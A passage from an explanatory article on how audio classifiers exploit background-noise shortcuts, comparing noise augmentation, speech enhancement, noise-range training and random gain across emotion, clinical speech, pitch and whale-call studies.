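| One random noise, known | 74.3, 47.9 | 86.8, 37.1 | 81.7, 47.0 |
| One random noise, estimated | 71.8, 48.1 | 89.2, 28.0 | 80.7, 44.9 |
| Exchange within batches, known | 75.3, 46.9 | 86.6, 36.4 | 81.1, 46.1 |
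| Exchange within batches, estimated | 73.2, 49.1 | 88.8, 28.3 | 81.9, 44.1 |

Adding all the other noises reduced the gap between noisy and clean clips to about one point when the noise was known. With estimated noise at 10 dB, the gap was about 12 points, compared with 66 points after standard training.

Adding one noise at a time left most of the gap in place. Amiri and colleagues suggest that the network learns to ignore the added noise, because it changes on every pass, and to use the original noise, which stays the same.

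After one noise is added, the original noise still helps a network guess the emotion. Suppose angry clips have kitchen noise and sad clips have park noise. A clip with both must be an angry clip with added park noise or a sad clip with added kitchen noise, so the noises rule out two of the four emotions. A network that picks either emotion whose noise is present is right half the time, twice as often as by guessing. In the noisy test, each clip has only its original noise, so the same rule gives the right emotion. With only two classes, adding one noise gives every clip both noises, so they no longer reveal the class. This is why adding a single noise worked in the 2024 experiment.

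Even with known noise, cross-augmentation left accuracy on clean clips 7 points below the 59.3% reference at 20 dB and 13.5 points below it at 10 dB. The extra noise probably hides some of the emotion in the voice during training, and the network never trains on clean speech. Compared with standard training on the same noisy clips, cross-augmentation with known noise still raised accuracy on clean clips by 8 points at 20 dB and by nearly 18 points at 10 dB.

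### Removing noise with speech enhancement

An obvious alternative is to remove the noise with speech enhancement, which is software that tries to recover clean speech from a noisy recording. Amiri and colleagues tested two neural networks designed for this. One estimates the clean speech directly, and the other is a generative model based on a method called a Schrödinger bridge. They enhanced the noisy clips and trained the emotion classifier on the results:

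| Enhancement in training | Original SNR | Accuracy on clips enhanced the same way | Accuracy on clean clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 20 dB | 75.4% | 27.7% |
| Direct estimate | 10 dB | 85.4% | 31.1% |
| Schrödinger bridge | 20 dB | 76.1% | 35.6% |
| Schrödinger bridge | 10 dB | 79.4% | 31.5% |

The classifiers did much better on enhanced clips than the 59.3% possible with clean speech. The extra information must have come from leftover noise or from artefacts, which are changes that the enhancement itself makes. A network that removes noise also damages some of the speech, and the damage depends on the noise. Kitchen and park noise overlap with the voice at different frequencies and times, so they leave different traces that still identify the emotion. At 20 dB, both classifiers did worse on clean clips than the one trained without enhancement, which scored 44.2%.

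Enhancement was more successful in an earlier study of the Pitt corpus, which contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) identified the patients with 98.9% accuracy from the silent parts alone. After they reduced the steady background noise and scaled each recording to the same peak, accuracy fell to 63.1%. Their recordings came from 168 patients and 99 healthy people. If the silent recordings had similar proportions, always answering "patient" would score about 63%, so the classifier may have had no usable cue left.

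The same noise-reduction software gave mixed results on other databases. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) applied it to five collections of clinical speech and trained classifiers on the silent parts, using three sets of features for each. Scores fell in 11 of the 15 comparisons and rose in the other four. The largest rise was in a collection of Parkinson's speech, where weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) went from 0.52 to 0.87. That collection has only 37 speakers, about seven of them in the test set, so a few speakers could account for much of the change.

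Enhancement can also make a classifier perform worse on new recordings. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Suresh Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the original Pitt corpus and on enhanced versions of it, then tested them on an independent collection. Their main classifier did best on that collection when trained on the original recordings, with a macro-F1 of 0.745. Enhancing the training and test recordings with the same method helped, but did not fully recover the loss.

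This is surprising because the original Pitt recordings contain such a strong noise cue. A classifier that relied only on that cue would have had no advantage on the independent collection, so this classifier must also have learned something about the speech. But the collection has only 56 recordings, so small differences between classifiers mean little.

### Choosing the range of noise levels

A classifier can be sensitive to noise even when the noise level does not differ significantly between the classes. *Beyond Decodability* (Kopar, Koudounas et al., 2026) studied classifiers for Alzheimer's disease trained on an enhanced selection of Pitt recordings. The average estimated SNR in the training set was 76.2 dB for healthy speakers and 78.5 dB for patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding white noise still changed up to 51% of one classifier's answers, compared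 with 8% for simulated echo.

The noise may have caused many of these changes by hiding the speech. In segments without speech, though, added noise mostly changed the classifier's answer from "Alzheimer's" to "healthy". Equal noise levels in training therefore do not guarantee stable answers at noise levels the classifier has never encountered.

Training on a wider range of noise levels can help. Bitra and Beigi (2026), in *Low-Rank Frequency Convolution and Noise-Range Augmentation for Real-Time Pitch Estimation*, varied the lowest SNR in the training data of a network that estimates musical pitch. Lowering this minimum from +6 to −20 dB raised accuracy at −20 dB from 2.4% to 22.4% and reduced accuracy on clean recordings by only 0.35 percentage points. They got the best results when the lowest training SNR was roughly 6 dB below the level expected in use.

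The distribution of noise levels also matters. Bitra and Beigi drew the ratio of noise amplitude to signal amplitude evenly between zero and a maximum. With a maximum of 10, half the training examples have an SNR below −14 dB and only a tenth are above 0 dB. Drawing the SNR evenly in decibels would produce many more examples with little noise.

Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Do Bioacoustic Foundation Models Hear Through the Noise?* that accuracy at one SNR does not necessarily carry over to another. They took underwater recordings of blue and fin whales from the Southern Ocean and sorted the segments with calls into three equal groups by SNR. They then built four training sets of the same size, one from each group and one from all three, with segments without calls drawn from a common pool. For each set, they trained a simple classifier on the outputs of four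 pretrained audio networks.

They measured average precision, which summarises how many of the reported detections are real as the detector finds more and more of the calls. Random guessing would score about 0.06, the share of test segments that contain a call. These are the results for the best of the four networks:

| Calls in training | Test on faint calls | Test on medium calls | Test on strong calls | Test on all three |
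|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.421 | 0.200 |
| All three | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.382 | 0.195 |

Training on faint calls gave the best result on faint calls, 0.115, but only 0.180 on strong ones. Mixed training slightly improved detection of faint and medium calls but worsened detection of strong ones, and it did not improve the result on the mixed test. Detection of faint calls was poor with every training set, possibly in part because human annotators missed some of these calls, so correct detections were counted as false alarms.

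In this study, classifiers generally did best when the training and test data had similar SNRs. A classifier trained only on noisy speech might therefore do slightly better on noisy recordings than on clean ones without using any shortcut. This effect makes small gaps in the cross-augmentation experiments hard to interpret, but it could not explain the 66-point gap after standard training.

### What random gain can and cannot do

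Random gain multiplies each training recording by a random factor, which makes a network less sensitive to volume. It reduces a difference in level between the classes but does not necessarily remove it. Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli use factors between 0.05 and 0.5, a range of 20 dB. Suppose that recordings of class A have a level of 4 and those of class B a level of 1, a gap of 12 dB. After random gain, A lies between 0.2 and 2 and B between 0.05 and 0.5. If the software draws the factors evenly from the range, a threshold at 0.5 classifies every B recording and 83% of A recordings correctly, or 92% overall.

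Scaling every recording to the same level before applying the random gain solves this problem, because the final level then depends only on the gain.

Random gain cannot remove an SNR shortcut, because it leaves the SNR unchanged. Equalising the level of recordings can also leave a shortcut in place. Jouaiti and Ma's classifier relied mainly on measures of loudness in the TORGO database of dysarthric speech. After they scaled the recordings to the same RMS level, other measures became the most important, but the classifier scored 0.92 on silent segments, compared with 0.90 before. We can't conclude much from the small rise, because TORGO has only 15 speakers and about three of them were in the test set. The high score still shows that equalising the level did not stop the classifier from telling the groups apart by their silences.
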